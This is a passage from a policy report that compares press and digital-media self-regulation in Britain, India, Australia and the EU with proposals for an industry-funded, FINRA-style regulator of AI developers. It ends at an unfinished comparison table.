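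Complaint figures partly support this view, though both sides choose the numbers that suit them. IPSO received 6,534 complaints and enquiries in 2025 and resolved more than two-thirds of those it investigated in the public's favour, according to *IPSO Annual Report*, an article on Journalism.co.uk. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for the campaign group Hacked Off, counts only 53 upheld complaints and 3,785 dismissed at the first stage. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of all recorded complaints ended with a finding or a settlement.

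A low rate alone does not prove leniency, since the total may include weak complaints and many about the same article. The Panel's more serious criticism is that IPSO applies its code too narrowly and does not deter repeated misconduct. IPSO, like Impress, was meant to be able to fine publishers up to £1 million. Reformers predicted in 2013 that, without a supervisor, it would never impose such a fine.

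The unused inducement, section 40, and the rival body, IPSO, probably explain most of the outcome. IPSO gave large publishers a regulator to point to when readers or politicians asked for one, and without section 40 they paid no penalty in legal costs for choosing it. If ministers had brought the section into force, IPSO might have applied for recognition, since its members would have had millions of pounds at stake. The objection to state involvement better explains the choice of newspapers like *The Guardian*, which also turned down IPSO, the more lenient option, although a newspaper may also stay out of both bodies simply to keep control of how it handles complaints.

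Any AI scheme that offers developers legal protection in return for certification would face a similar risk. If the protection depends on a later political decision, developers can wait to see whether it is granted before they join. If they can also set up a less demanding body with a similar name, they can point to it when asked why they have not joined the official one.

### Why small publishers joined

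Small publishers get more for their membership fees than large ones do. One libel claim can ruin them, and few have lawyers on staff. Impress offers them arbitration, advice on standards and a trustmark to show readers, and the Act protects them from exemplary damages. Press Gazette reported that Impress charges non-members between £1,750 and £3,750 per party for arbitration. Members pay nothing beyond their membership fee, which starts at £50 a year.

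The Act exempts qualifying micro-businesses from the special rules unless they join an approved regulator, so the smallest publishers could benefit from joining but risked little by staying out. Some publishers also joined out of conviction. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of the magazine *Prospect*, told Impress that he had taken an active part in the evidence to Leveson and chose the regulator closest to what Leveson had recommended.

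A national newspaper already has lawyers and a well-known name, and it receives many more complaints than a small publisher, so it gains less from joining and gives up more. The scheme therefore attracted low-risk publishers but not most of the companies whose conduct had led to the inquiry. A voluntary AI body could easily end up with dozens of start-ups and none of the frontier developers.

Because most of its members are small, Impress also raises little money from dues. If 120 publishers each paid the minimum fee, it would collect £6,000 a year. Some pay more, but dues on this scale could hardly support a regulator. The Charter allows the Panel to charge a recognised regulator up to £220,000 a year, before inflation, for its periodic reviews. Split among 120 publishers, the maximum would be more than £1,800 each.

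Donors have filled Impress's funding gap. Press Gazette reported that a charity, the Independent Press Regulation Trust, promised Impress at least four years of funding early on. The money came from Max Mosley, a former head of motor racing's governing body who had won privacy damages from a newspaper. Impress's chief executive admitted that the link had given critics a "very easy stick" to beat it with, according to Press Gazette.

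The News Media Association criticised donor funding, citing a poll it had commissioned. City AM's *That don’t impress me much* reported that 49 per cent of adults polled wanted the industry to pay for press regulation and 4 per cent favoured wealthy donors. The association had an obvious interest in the result, but donor funding is a real weakness. A regulator that no longer relies on its members' money needs donors to keep paying, and they can leave more easily than an industry can.

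Impress still relied on a grant in 2025. The Panel completed its third review on 22 April 2025 and found that Impress met all 29 criteria, including the one on funding, with an indicative budget to March 2029. The Panel also recorded that Impress had never issued a fine and that one application for arbitration was being passed to an arbitrator. Recognition is therefore better evidence of how Impress is set up than of how it would handle a large publisher that refused to cooperate.

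The Panel's *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2026) covered the whole press. It concluded that inaccurate and intrusive reporting was causing serious and continuing harm, according to a press release carried by Totnes Pulse. The Panel can report this to Parliament every year, but most of the newspapers with the largest readerships do not belong to the only regulator it can inspect.

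## India's three-tier system for digital publishers

In February 2021, India's government issued rules that required digital news sites and streaming services to join a private complaints body overseen by a committee of civil servants. Britain, by contrast, had left publishers free to ignore its Charter. A court suspended the central provisions of India's rules within six months, yet publishers kept registering such bodies with the government. India has since tried private regulators for financial technology firms and for online games played for money, though the gaming scheme never started.

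### Three levels, and a code the industry did not write

Part III of the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) contains the system. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting runs it and called the design a "soft touch co-regulatory architecture" in *Awareness initiatives and webinars conducted by the Ministry* (2022).

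Level one is the publisher. It must follow a code of ethics, appoint a grievance officer based in India, display that officer's contact details and belong to a level-two body. The government wrote the code and attached it to the Rules. For news, the code consists mainly of the Press Council of India's norms of journalistic conduct and the programme code for cable television.

Level two is what the Rules call a self-regulating body, formed by publishers or their associations. It advises members on the code and hears complaints the members have not settled. It can warn or censure a publisher and require an apology, a disclaimer or, for streaming services, a different age rating. The Rules give it no power to fine anyone. If it thinks content must be removed to prevent serious crime or protect national security, it has to refer the matter to the ministry.

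The ministry, at the third level, is supposed to publish a charter for the private bodies, including codes of practice, and set up an Inter-Departmental Committee to hear complaints that reach this level. "Charter" here means only a guidance document, and a body gains recognition by registering.

The Indian bodies have authority over complaints but, unlike FINRA or a British press regulator, do not set the standards. This is a limited form of self-regulation that makes little use of the industry's expertise.

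### One complaint, from reader to ministry

Suppose a reader complains to a small news site on 1 March that a story breaks the code. The site must acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours and decide it within 15 days, by 16 March. If it misses that deadline, the complaint goes up to the site's self-regulating body. If the site rejects the complaint on the last day, the reader has another 15 days, until 31 March, to appeal to the same body.

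The body then has 15 days, until 15 April, to decide. A reader who is still unhappy has until 30 April to appeal to the ministry. If the site ignores the body's decision, the body must refer the site to the ministry within 15 days of the compliance deadline.

At the top tier, the Inter-Departmental Committee, made up mostly of officials from ministries such as Home Affairs and Defence, hears the case and recommends an outcome. The ministry can make the recommendation an order if its most senior civil servant approves. The Rules set short deadlines for the two lower tiers, which private parties run, but no comparable deadline for the committee.

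A separate emergency power lets the ministry block content before it hears the publisher. The committee reviews the decision within 48 hours, and level two has no role in either step.

### Who can lead a body

The head of each body must be a retired judge of the Supreme Court or a High Court, or an "independent eminent person" from media, broadcasting, entertainment, child rights, human rights or another relevant field. The body can have up to six other members, all experts in such fields. It must apply for registration within 30 days of forming. Before registering it, the ministry checks that its membership meets these conditions and that it has accepted its functions under the Rules.

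The government does not choose the members of the self-regulatory bodies. Scroll's *Digital media rules* reported that Prakash Javadekar, the minister at the time, had promised that no government appointee would sit on them. This gives the bodies some independence, but less than it seems, because the government controls the code and the final appeal.

The requirement has produced quite different panels. The News Broadcasters Federation, a trade association, recruited a former Chief Justice of India, according to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Registration of News Broadcasters Federation- Professional News Broadcasting Standards Authority* (2021). The panel's five other members included a former chief information commissioner, the editorial director of one television network and the chief managing editor of another, News Live. The list of member sites includes what appears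 to be News Live's website. Britain's Charter would have barred a serving editor from the board. India's Rules require independence only of an eminent person who heads the body, so editors can fill the other seats when a retired judge is the chair.

DIGIPUB News India Foundation, an association of online news outlets, chose people from outside the industry for its self-regulatory body. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Registration of DIGIPUBB News India Foundation as self-regulatory body* (2022) lists Madan Lokur, a retired Supreme Court judge, as chair, alongside the founder of a charitable trust and the national convenor of a sanitation workers' movement. A third body, the Indian Digital Publishers Content Grievance Council, used the option of a chairperson who is not a judge, and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2021) registered it with a historian and former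 university vice-chancellor in that role.

The option of appointing an eminent person instead of a retired judge matters for small associations, which may not know a retired judge or be able to pay one. It also lets the ministry decide who is eminent enough, and an official could use that discretion to delay registering a body the government dislikes. The ministry did register DIGIPUB, whose founding members include outlets that often criticise the government. The approvals were not especially slow. The News Broadcasters Federation wrote to the ministry in June 2021 and received its registration in August. Media9 Digital Media Federation wrote in October 2021, and the ministry approved it on 3 January 2022 (Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, 2022).

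### Who joined, and at what cost

Five bodies had registered by April 2022, according to the minister's answer in *Self Regulatory Bodies Under IT Rules, 2021* (Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, 2022). By December there were nine, the news site Siasat reported in *Print and Digital Media Association gets government approval*. The newest of the nine, the Print and Digital Media Association, had 47 digital news publishers as members. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2024) also lists a body for streaming services, the Digital Media Content Regulatory Council, whose parent association applied in May 2023, so there are at least ten bodies if none has closed.

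A single self-regulatory body can have few members. DIGIPUB began with 11 outlets, including Scroll, The Wire and Alt News, according to The News Minute's *11 digital news publishers form DIGIPUB News India Foundation*. The News Broadcasters Federation listed 27 web addresses, but some companies had more than one, including Republic, a television group, which had three. The ministry refused to exempt the websites of publishers that also had a newspaper or television channel, but told these publishers they could ask their existing self-regulatory bodies to serve as level two, according to the Free Press Journal's *Govt refuses to exempt mainstream media from new IT rules*.

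Most publishers probably do not belong to a self-regulatory body. In 2025 a minister told Parliament that more than 4,300 digital news publishers and streaming platforms had given the government their details (Indian Broadcasting World, *Over 4k digital news publishers, OTT platforms have furnished info*, 2025). Ten bodies with 47 members each would cover about 11 per cent of them, though this is only a rough guide because some bodies may be much larger.

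The Rules do not regulate the fees a body charges. DIGIPUB, for instance, sets different fees for organisations and individual journalists, and its registration letter places no conditions on either. By contrast, FINRA must file its fees with a supervisor, and the British Charter requires fair and non-discriminatory membership terms. No Indian body has to admit a small site, even though the site is nominally required to join one. Rejected sites could form their own body if they found a judge or an eminent person to lead it.

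Handling complaints may burden publishers more than paying dues. Under the Rules, every publisher, even a site run by one person, needs a grievance officer who can answer a complaint within a day and decide it within 15. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2021) reported that Abhishek Srivastava, who convenes an Indian coalition against attacks on journalists, called the Rules an existential threat to small digital outlets because of the cost of compliance. He expected local and rural journalists who work largely alone to suffer most, and he feared that people could use the system to file a complaint against every story. His fear about complaints seems to me better founded than his fear about compliance costs, because a reader can file a complaint with almost no effort and each one gives the publisher another 15-day deadline.

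Having several bodies creates a different risk, because a publisher can leave a strict one for a lenient one. The ministry's letters require only that the body report the change. Britain had this problem with IPSO and Impress. In India, the same supervisor at least oversees all the bodies, and a reader can appeal to it from any of them.

### What the courts suspended

On 14 August 2021 the Bombay High Court stayed rule 9(1), which obliges publishers to follow the code, and rule 9(3), which sets up the three levels. Its main concern was free speech. It also thought the government had probably gone beyond the parent statute by imposing the Press Council's norms as legal duties, since they were never meant to be enforceable in this way. The court left the Inter-Departmental Committee and the emergency blocking power in place. The Madras High Court then said the stay applied throughout India.

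The challenges are now together before the Delhi High Court, where arguments began in November 2024. The court had still not issued a final ruling in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Tech Ticker Edition 76* (2026).

When the minister was asked in Parliament what legal basis the private bodies had after the stay, he replied that they register under rule 12, at the publishers' own request, and that the court had not stayed that rule. The order therefore turned a compulsory scheme into something close to a voluntary one. At least four more bodies registered after that answer, including DIGIPUB, even though its chairperson, Dhanya Rajendran, had challenged the Rules in the Delhi High Court in 2021.

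Some of these publishers may have wanted to be able to cite a respectable panel, and others may have been preparing for the stay to end. The second motive seems stronger to me. Joining early is an easy precaution if a court could revive the duty at any time, and an association with its own panel ready will not have to accept someone else's.

However, DIGIPUB's registration letter, written eight months after the stay, requires the body to ensure that its members agree to adhere to the Rules. Publishers who register may therefore be consenting to much of what the court had stopped the government from imposing. It is unclear how far that consent would bind them while the stay lasts.

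The government also continues to describe the system as though it were fully in force. In August 2026 it told Parliament that the three-tier mechanism handles complaints under the code and that the ministry forwards complaints it receives to the relevant streaming platforms, according to webindia123's *Violation of Code of Ethics addressed under three-tier grievance redressal mechanism* (2026).

The government has often acted directly against content it considers obscene. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2025) reported that it blocked 18 streaming platforms in March 2024, using a different power in the Information Technology Act. By July 2026 the government had disabled access to 50 platforms over two years, according to The Tribune's *Govt disabled 50 OTT platforms in two years*. Some of those blocks may have been justified, but a government that can block a service outright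 has little need for a private body that can only ask for an apology. Belonging to such a body also gives a service little protection against being blocked.

Draft amendments of 30 March 2026 would give the top level a larger role. According to Mondaq, the committee could take up matters the ministry refers to it without waiting for a complaint, and its reach would extend to ordinary users who post about news and current affairs. After meetings with industry and civil society in April, officials indicated they would probably narrow the wording. CPJ wants the government to withdraw the amendments. Its representative Kunal Majumder said that regulating independent journalists "like large media corporations will silence critical reporting".

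### The gaming bodies that never started

In April 2023 the government amended the same Rules to create self-regulatory bodies for online games played for money. A body would have checked each game and certified it as permissible if, among other things, it did not involve betting on an outcome. Platforms could have hosted and advertised a game only after a body had certified it.

The conditions were stricter than those for publishers. An applicant had to be a not-for-profit company with enough money and staff for the work, and its members had to represent the industry. Its directors had to have no conflicts of interest and include people who knew the gaming business, an educationist, a mental health expert and someone experienced in protecting children's rights. The Ministry of Electronics and IT could suspend or revoke a designation.

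The new duties for gaming companies would begin only three months after the ministry had designated at least three self-regulatory bodies. It designated none, so the duties never took effect. Industry groups applied, but Indian press reports in early 2024 said that the ministry found them too close to the large gaming companies. A body that represents an industry and is funded by it will struggle to show that the industry does not control it. The ministry could have partly addressed this problem by appointing some directors itself. It had also required three designated bodies before the scheme could start, whereas Britain's cost rules needed only one approved regulator.

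Parliament ended the experiment in August 2025 with the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act. The Act bans online money games, whether of skill or chance, along with their advertising and related payments, and provides for a public authority to oversee e-sports and other permitted games. According to The Tribune, the government presents the Act as a response to digital addiction and financial harm among young people. A working private regulator might not have prevented the ban, since those concerns went well beyond verifying games. But after two years the companies had not formed a body the ministry trusted, so they had no record of self-regulation to cite in their defense.

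The Bombay High Court struck down another part of the April 2023 amendments in September 2024, which had let the government set up a unit to flag false information about government business on social media. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear the government's appeal but left the ruling in force, according to Business Standard's *SC to hear Centre's plea against HC order striking down IT rules*.

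### The Reserve Bank's conditions for fintech

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, was more careful in its May 2024 framework for SROs in financial technology (fintech). Fintech firms choose whether to join. The Reserve Bank recognises the SRO, can send observers to its board and can withdraw recognition.

Unlike the publishers' Rules, the framework sets requirements for ownership and finances. An SRO must be a not-for-profit company and must reach a net worth of 20 million rupees, about $240,000 at the time, within a year of recognition or before it starts work, whichever comes first. No shareholder, alone or acting with others, may hold 10 per cent or more of its capital. At least a third of the directors, including the chair, must be independent and have no active link with a fintech firm.

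Because each shareholder must own less than 10 per cent of an SRO, it needs at least 11 shareholders. Fintech has enough firms for that. An AI body owned equally by a dozen frontier developers would only just pass, at 8.3 per cent each, and one owned by the five or six largest would fail unless it brought in smaller firms or outside shareholders. The rule would therefore be a useful check on an AI regulator, although a firm with 8 per cent of the shares could still gain influence in other ways, such as by paying most of the dues.

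The board rule is weaker, because on a board of nine, six directors could come from the industry and outvote the three independent ones. The Reserve Bank can presumably tolerate this because it already regulates banks and many lenders directly and knows the business well. In August 2024, three months after publishing the framework, it recognised its first fintech SRO, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment. The gaming ministry had no comparable experience and never found an applicant it was willing to trust.

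### What India plans for AI

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and IT published in November 2025, recommend against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws and on voluntary measures, such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, which the government could encourage with incentives. They also recommend that companies publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. This complaint process resembles level one of the publishers' system, but the guidelines put no registered private body above it and no committee to hear appeals. They propose a governance group of public bodies to coordinate policy, advised by an expert committee and the country's AI Safety Institute.

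The closest Indian proposal to giving an SRO a role in AI comes from finance. In August 2025, a Reserve Bank committee recommended that a recognised SRO or an industry body develop and maintain a toolkit that financial firms could use to check their AI systems for qualities such as fairness and transparency. This would give an existing SRO a technical job, but it would not create a regulator for the companies that build AI models, and neither document proposes applying the three tiers to them.

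India may instead give official guidance more force. In March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and IT issued an advisory on licensing for AI, and revised it soon afterwards when the industry objected. Such advisories have not been binding. The March 2026 draft would require online platforms to comply with advisories to keep the safe harbour that protects them from liability for what their users post. In August an official said the ministry might bring in this part separately, and the version he described also covered codes of practice, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

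Several American proposals would also offer AI developers a safe harbour. Under the Indian draft, though, the ministry would write the guidance and could change it without going to Parliament, which Mondaq lists among the main objections. India's safe harbour also covers only intermediaries, the law's term for services that carry other people's content. Chatbots generate their own answers, and the 2025 guidelines left open how far the term covers them.

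## Registered codes in Australia and the European Union

India's government wrote the code for digital publishers and left private bodies to apply it. In Australia, by contrast, industry associations draft online safety codes, and a public regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, decides whether to register them and then enforces them. Companies also heavily influenced the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, but each company chooses whether to sign it. Industry influences both systems through drafting. Neither system charters a private body, so there is no board to capture and no dues to pay.

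### How Australia registers a code

The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, according to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. These include social media, search engines and app stores. "Relevant electronic services" let users communicate with one another, and include messaging apps and online games. "Designated internet services" are most other websites and apps, including many AI services.

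The regulator, eSafety, says it has to ask industry for a draft before it can write rules itself. On 11 April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked six trade associations for codes on the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The associations held a public consultation that September and submitted drafts in November, according to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*. In February 2023 Inman Grant told them the drafts were unlikely to qualify. They submitted new versions on 31 March.

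To be registered, a code must provide "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. This test is broad, so the Commissioner has more discretion to reject a code than the SEC has to reject a FINRA rule. However, the SEC can also amend a rule itself, whereas the Commissioner sends a weak code back or refuses to register it.

At the end of May 2023 Inman Grant accepted five codes, which took effect on 16 December, and refused two. She held back the code for search engines because it did not cover the generative AI that search companies had just announced. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for that code records that the associations revised it in July and again in August. She registered it in September. Adding a new risk to the code took a little over three months. AI rules will often need changes like this, and a regulator can get them fairly quickly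 while the industry is still waiting for approval.

### Why two codes failed

One of the refused codes covered designated internet services, which include file storage such as Apple's iCloud. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023), the code would not have required storage services to look for known child abuse or terrorist material, or to invest in ways to disrupt the spread of new material. A service that considered itself unable to review users' files would not have had to enforce its own terms of use.

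The associations replied that they could not agree to scanning because of privacy concerns and differences between services. eSafety pointed to hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images and does not review the content. It added that suitable tools existed for businesses with fewer resources. This is a good answer for known images but not for new ones, and eSafety acknowledged that many tools for finding new material were not yet proven at scale. For new material, it made the more modest demand that companies invest in such tools.

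The objection about terms of use is the most relevant to AI. eSafety feared that companies would judge their capabilities by how their services already worked and would never redesign them. An AI code that required only feasible safeguards would have the same flaw, because a developer determines much of what is feasible when it designs the model.

The other refused code covered relevant electronic services, including dating sites and online games. eSafety announced that it too failed to provide appropriate safeguards.

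### The regulator's own standard

If the Commissioner requests a code and refuses to register the one she receives, she can write a binding standard for that section of the industry (eSafety, 2024). Inman Grant published two draft standards in November 2023, took comments for 31 days and registered the final versions on 21 June 2024. They took effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusals and 32 months after her first request. Until then, the two sections had no code or standard in force for this material.

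AI developers can release several generations of models in 32 months, so an AI regulator with the same power should start drafting its fallback while the industry is still drafting the code.

The fallback was slow, but it seems to have strengthened the Commissioner's position when she sought a second set of codes. She requested these on 1 July 2024, to protect children from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm. eSafety reported that, after several extensions, she told the industry in April 2025 that none of the drafts met the required protections and gave it until 20 May to fix them. According to Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*, she accepted three codes in June and sought further commitments on the others, including one that covered AI systems. She registered the remaining six on 9 September, and eSafety's *Online Safety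 Codes and Standards* gives 9 March 2026 as the date they took effect.

This time she did not need to write a standard. This fits DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, since the associations had just seen her carry out a threat to step in. The associations may also have been responding to the political mood, since Australia was then preparing to ban children under 16 from social media.

### What the rules require of AI services

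eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) sorts AI services by what they do.

| Kind of service | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact generative AI service | Services that can generate pornographic or banned material | Detect known child abuse images, resource trust and safety work, run development programmes, handle complaints |
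| Model distribution platform | Sites where users can upload AI models and others can obtain them | Set terms of use, respond to illegal material, disrupt its spread, handle complaints |
| Enterprise service | Services sold to organisations, including AI models that they build into their own products | Supply documents on request, notify eSafety of certain new features |

A generative AI service stays out of the first category if its controls make the risk of generating such content immaterial. This gives developers a good reason to build in safeguards from the start, although they are the first to judge whether their controls are good enough.

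The standard's duties on a platform mainly cover the models and material it hosts. If someone downloads a model and generates illegal images on their own computer, those images do not count as part of the platform, except under some of the rules on complaints.

Companies that only sell model access to other businesses also have few duties, while a start-up that builds a consumer app on the same model can fall into the first category. The start-up then has heavier duties, even though it may know much less about the model's weaknesses than the company that trained it. The standard makes some allowance for this, because a service's scale and reach help determine which measures are proportionate.

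The second set of codes added rules for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. According to eSafety, these services must either stop generating sexually explicit and other restricted material or check users' ages, and they must provide information about crisis and mental health services. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) applies a similar approach to chatbots inside social networks. A chatbot whose main purpose is to generate one kind of restricted material, such as extreme violence, automatically falls into the highest risk tier for that material, but the company must still assess the risk that it will generate other kinds.

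### Small AI companies under a code they did not write

Large AI companies were better prepared for these rules than small ones. A week before the March deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products, as reported in iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. Nine had introduced or announced age checks. Another 11 filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block Australian users. The remaining 30 had taken no apparent steps. Most of the large chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had begun to act. The review relied on test prompts and public statements, so it may have missed some preparations.

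The way Australia drafts its codes probably contributed to this. The six associations that developed the first codes represented established industries such as telecommunications, software and games. One of them, Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), also led the drafting of the AI code. Its head of policy, Jennifer Duxbury, said that eSafety was trying to notify chatbot services, but that "any service operating in Australia is responsible for understanding its legal obligations". She described the law fairly, but a small chatbot company abroad could easily have missed the drafting, and a registered code binds every provider in its section of the industry whether or not an association represents it.

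Some companion services also lacked the staff to do what the codes require. eSafety found that Nomi and Chub AI had nobody dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. Character.AI, a better-known rival, added age checks after eSafety questioned it, while Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Another small service, HammerAI, told Reuters that it would block Australians. Such exits leave more of the market to large companies. But a company with no safety staff is arguably not ready to offer companion chatbots that children can use, so the exits are not necessarily a fault in the codes.

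A company that helps write a code may still dislike the result. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, took part in drafting the age-check rules. When they took effect, it chose to offer only non-sexual content on its free services in Australia instead of checking ages, according to a statement by the regulator in Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites and more*.

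### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

When a company breaks a registered code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply. A company that breaches the direction faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*.

eSafety (2026) issued the first direction under the new codes in May 2026, two months after they took effect. It gave an Argentina-based "nudify" service, which creates fake nude images, 14 days to comply. eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) classified the service as a high-impact generative AI service in the top risk tier. The service allegedly breached the code by lacking age checks, both for generating restricted material and for viewing pornography. Offering the service in Australia was enough to make the provider part of the Australian industry under the code.

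eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists seven cases between August 2025 and 6 November 2026. Four arose under the standards that the Commissioner wrote after her refusals, and three under the second set of industry codes. None arose under the six codes she registered in 2023. Companies may be obeying those codes, but the two sections whose drafts she refused also seem to contain many of the riskiest services, which supports her decision to hold out for more.

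The most important case is probably the one now in court against the messaging service Telegram. The Commissioner alleges, among other things, that Telegram failed to detect and remove known terrorist material. The games company Roblox instead gave undertakings, including one on tools to stop adults from contacting children under 16 without a parent's consent.

eSafety withheld the names of four of the seven services on public safety grounds. This makes sense for a service that creates fake nudes, since publicity could bring it more users. It also means that eSafety cannot use the loss of a good reputation as a punishment.

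Under the industry-drafted codes, no company had to follow more than one code or standard for the same service. The Commissioner feared that social networks with chat functions would use this to choose the more convenient rules, so she wrote her standard for relevant electronic services to override any code. The purpose, according to an internal email, was "to stop forum shopping". X Corp, which runs the social network X, challenged the override.

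On 12 August 2026, X won *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026) in the Federal Court of Australia. Justice Raper held that a service that counts as social media under the Act cannot also be a relevant electronic service. X therefore remains under the social media code of 2023, which its trade association, DIGI, helped to draft. The decision to register a code now matters more, because a regulator that accepts a weak code for one section of an industry cannot rely on a stricter standard for another section to fill the gaps.

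The courts have penalised X for breaching a duty under the Act that does not depend on a code. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* reports that X agreed in 2026 to pay A$650,000 for an incomplete answer to the Commissioner's questions about child sexual exploitation material.

Parliament has since added a much broader duty of this kind, evidently because it did not think codes about particular kinds of material were enough. On 25 November 2026 it passed a Digital Duty of Care, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026), a post by an online safety education group. Online services, including AI services, will have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm or risk fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. For a company with revenue above A$990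 million, that is more than the maximum fine for breaching a direction under the codes. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported that the lower house had also extended the bill to chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage children to depend on them.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Legislators added general-purpose AI models to it late and left their providers' duties rather vague, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Formal technical standards would have taken too long to fill in the detail, so legislators also opted for a code of practice.

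Independent experts chaired the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants from industry, academia and civil society. The code came out in July 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 56 of the Act as giving model providers the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one. They also report concerns that several leading American developers had privileged access near the end, which gave them too much influence over the final text. Their source is an article that Oueslati co-wrote, so this is not independent confirmation. The concern is still plausible, because the companies that know most about what is workable are also the ones the code restricts.

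Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way. Signatories get detailed guidance on how to meet their legal duties, while a provider that refuses must work out its own approach and be ready to defend it. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused and still opposed the code publicly. The leading AI companies have been far more willing to sign than Britain's national newspapers were to join a recognised regulator, probably because the AI companies must comply with the underlying law even if they don't sign.

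The most demanding duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on how much computing power goes into training. A developer must notify the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for this category. Under the code, it also submits a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will identify, assess and reduce risks such as loss of control over the model. By the time it puts the model on the market, it must supply a report on that model's test results and safeguards, although it can sometimes deliver the report up to 15 business days late.

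The framework resembles the safety policies that developers already wrote on their own, but developers must now send it and any update to the AI Office, a public authority, within five business days of confirming the text. A developer that weakened its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to submit the new version. This makes the change harder to hide, but it does not by itself make the developer keep its original promise.

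### When industry falls short

The European record is less reassuring than Australia's when industry does not deliver on time. The AI Act relies on technical standards to spell out the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in education and the courts. A standards body drawn largely from industry writes these standards, and the Commission can issue its own binding specifications only if that process fails. The standards were late, and according to Gardhouse and colleagues, this was a key reason European lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

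In Australia, the regulator wrote the rules itself when the industry's drafts were not good enough. The European Union delayed applying its law while it waited for the standards, which gave companies more time whether or not they had caused the delay. Australia's method is not quick either, but it gives industry less reason to stall.

Small companies have different problems in each system. A small Australian chatbot developer depends on a trade association to speak for it in the drafting, and the finished code binds it whether or not its views were represented. The European drafting was open to many more people, although even an open process favours companies that can spare people to attend. A small model provider can also decline to sign the European code. However, a start-up that builds products on another company's model is not a model provider, so it had only a supporting role in writing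 rules that affect what it can learn about that model.

### How much discretion a code should leave

Critics of the European code object that it leaves too much to the companies. Under the code, companies choose measures that are "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and justify their choices. The code lists possible safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) but does not require any particular one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it recognises loss of control as a systemic risk but contains no specific measures such as model-level emergency stops. Two developers could follow the code in very different ways, and the AI Office would have trouble proving that either had broken it.

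A regulator also cannot assume that companies acting in good faith will reach the same answer. The AI Act generally relies on companies to classify their own systems, and in one study experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. The study concerned the Act's risk categories, not the code, but it suggests how far honest judgements could differ.

The usual reply is that flexible rules can keep up with the technology. This is persuasive for safety tests. If a code had required Anthropic's quick tests for biological risk by name, it would have locked in a measure that now does little to establish whether a model poses that risk. The code is also looser in some areas than in others, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe its demands on misuse and cybersecurity as extensive.

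eSafety's *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025) bases the duties of some services on their own assessment of risk. In Australia's most recent listed case, in November 2026, eSafety acted against a service for failing to carry out these assessments and to supply its risk profile and reasoning on request. eSafety did not have to prove that the service had chosen the wrong safeguards, so a regulator can enforce a duty to explain even when the choice of safeguards is left open.

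A company that supplies a weak explanation is harder to deal with, because the regulator needs staff who can tell why the reasoning is poor. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to pay for that expertise. Until the AI Office has enough of it, the code will probably help the office more in identifying developers that have done no serious assessment than in correcting assessments that are too generous.

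## Proposals for a FINRA for AI

A supervisor with too few experts will struggle to correct a developer that judges its own model too generously. Several American proposals from 2026 try to work around this shortage by having the AI industry fund a private regulator, modelled on FINRA and supervised by a federal agency. This regulator could pay higher salaries than a government office can. The idea reached the White House less than three months after it appeared in a law student's article. A compulsory version would need an act of Congress.

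### Four versions of the idea

Thomas, then at Harvard Law School, published the first version of the proposal in April 2026. Google's June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), linked to his article and called its own version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called for a similar American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the Trump administration. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

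CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models for the federal government.

| | Thomas (July version) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
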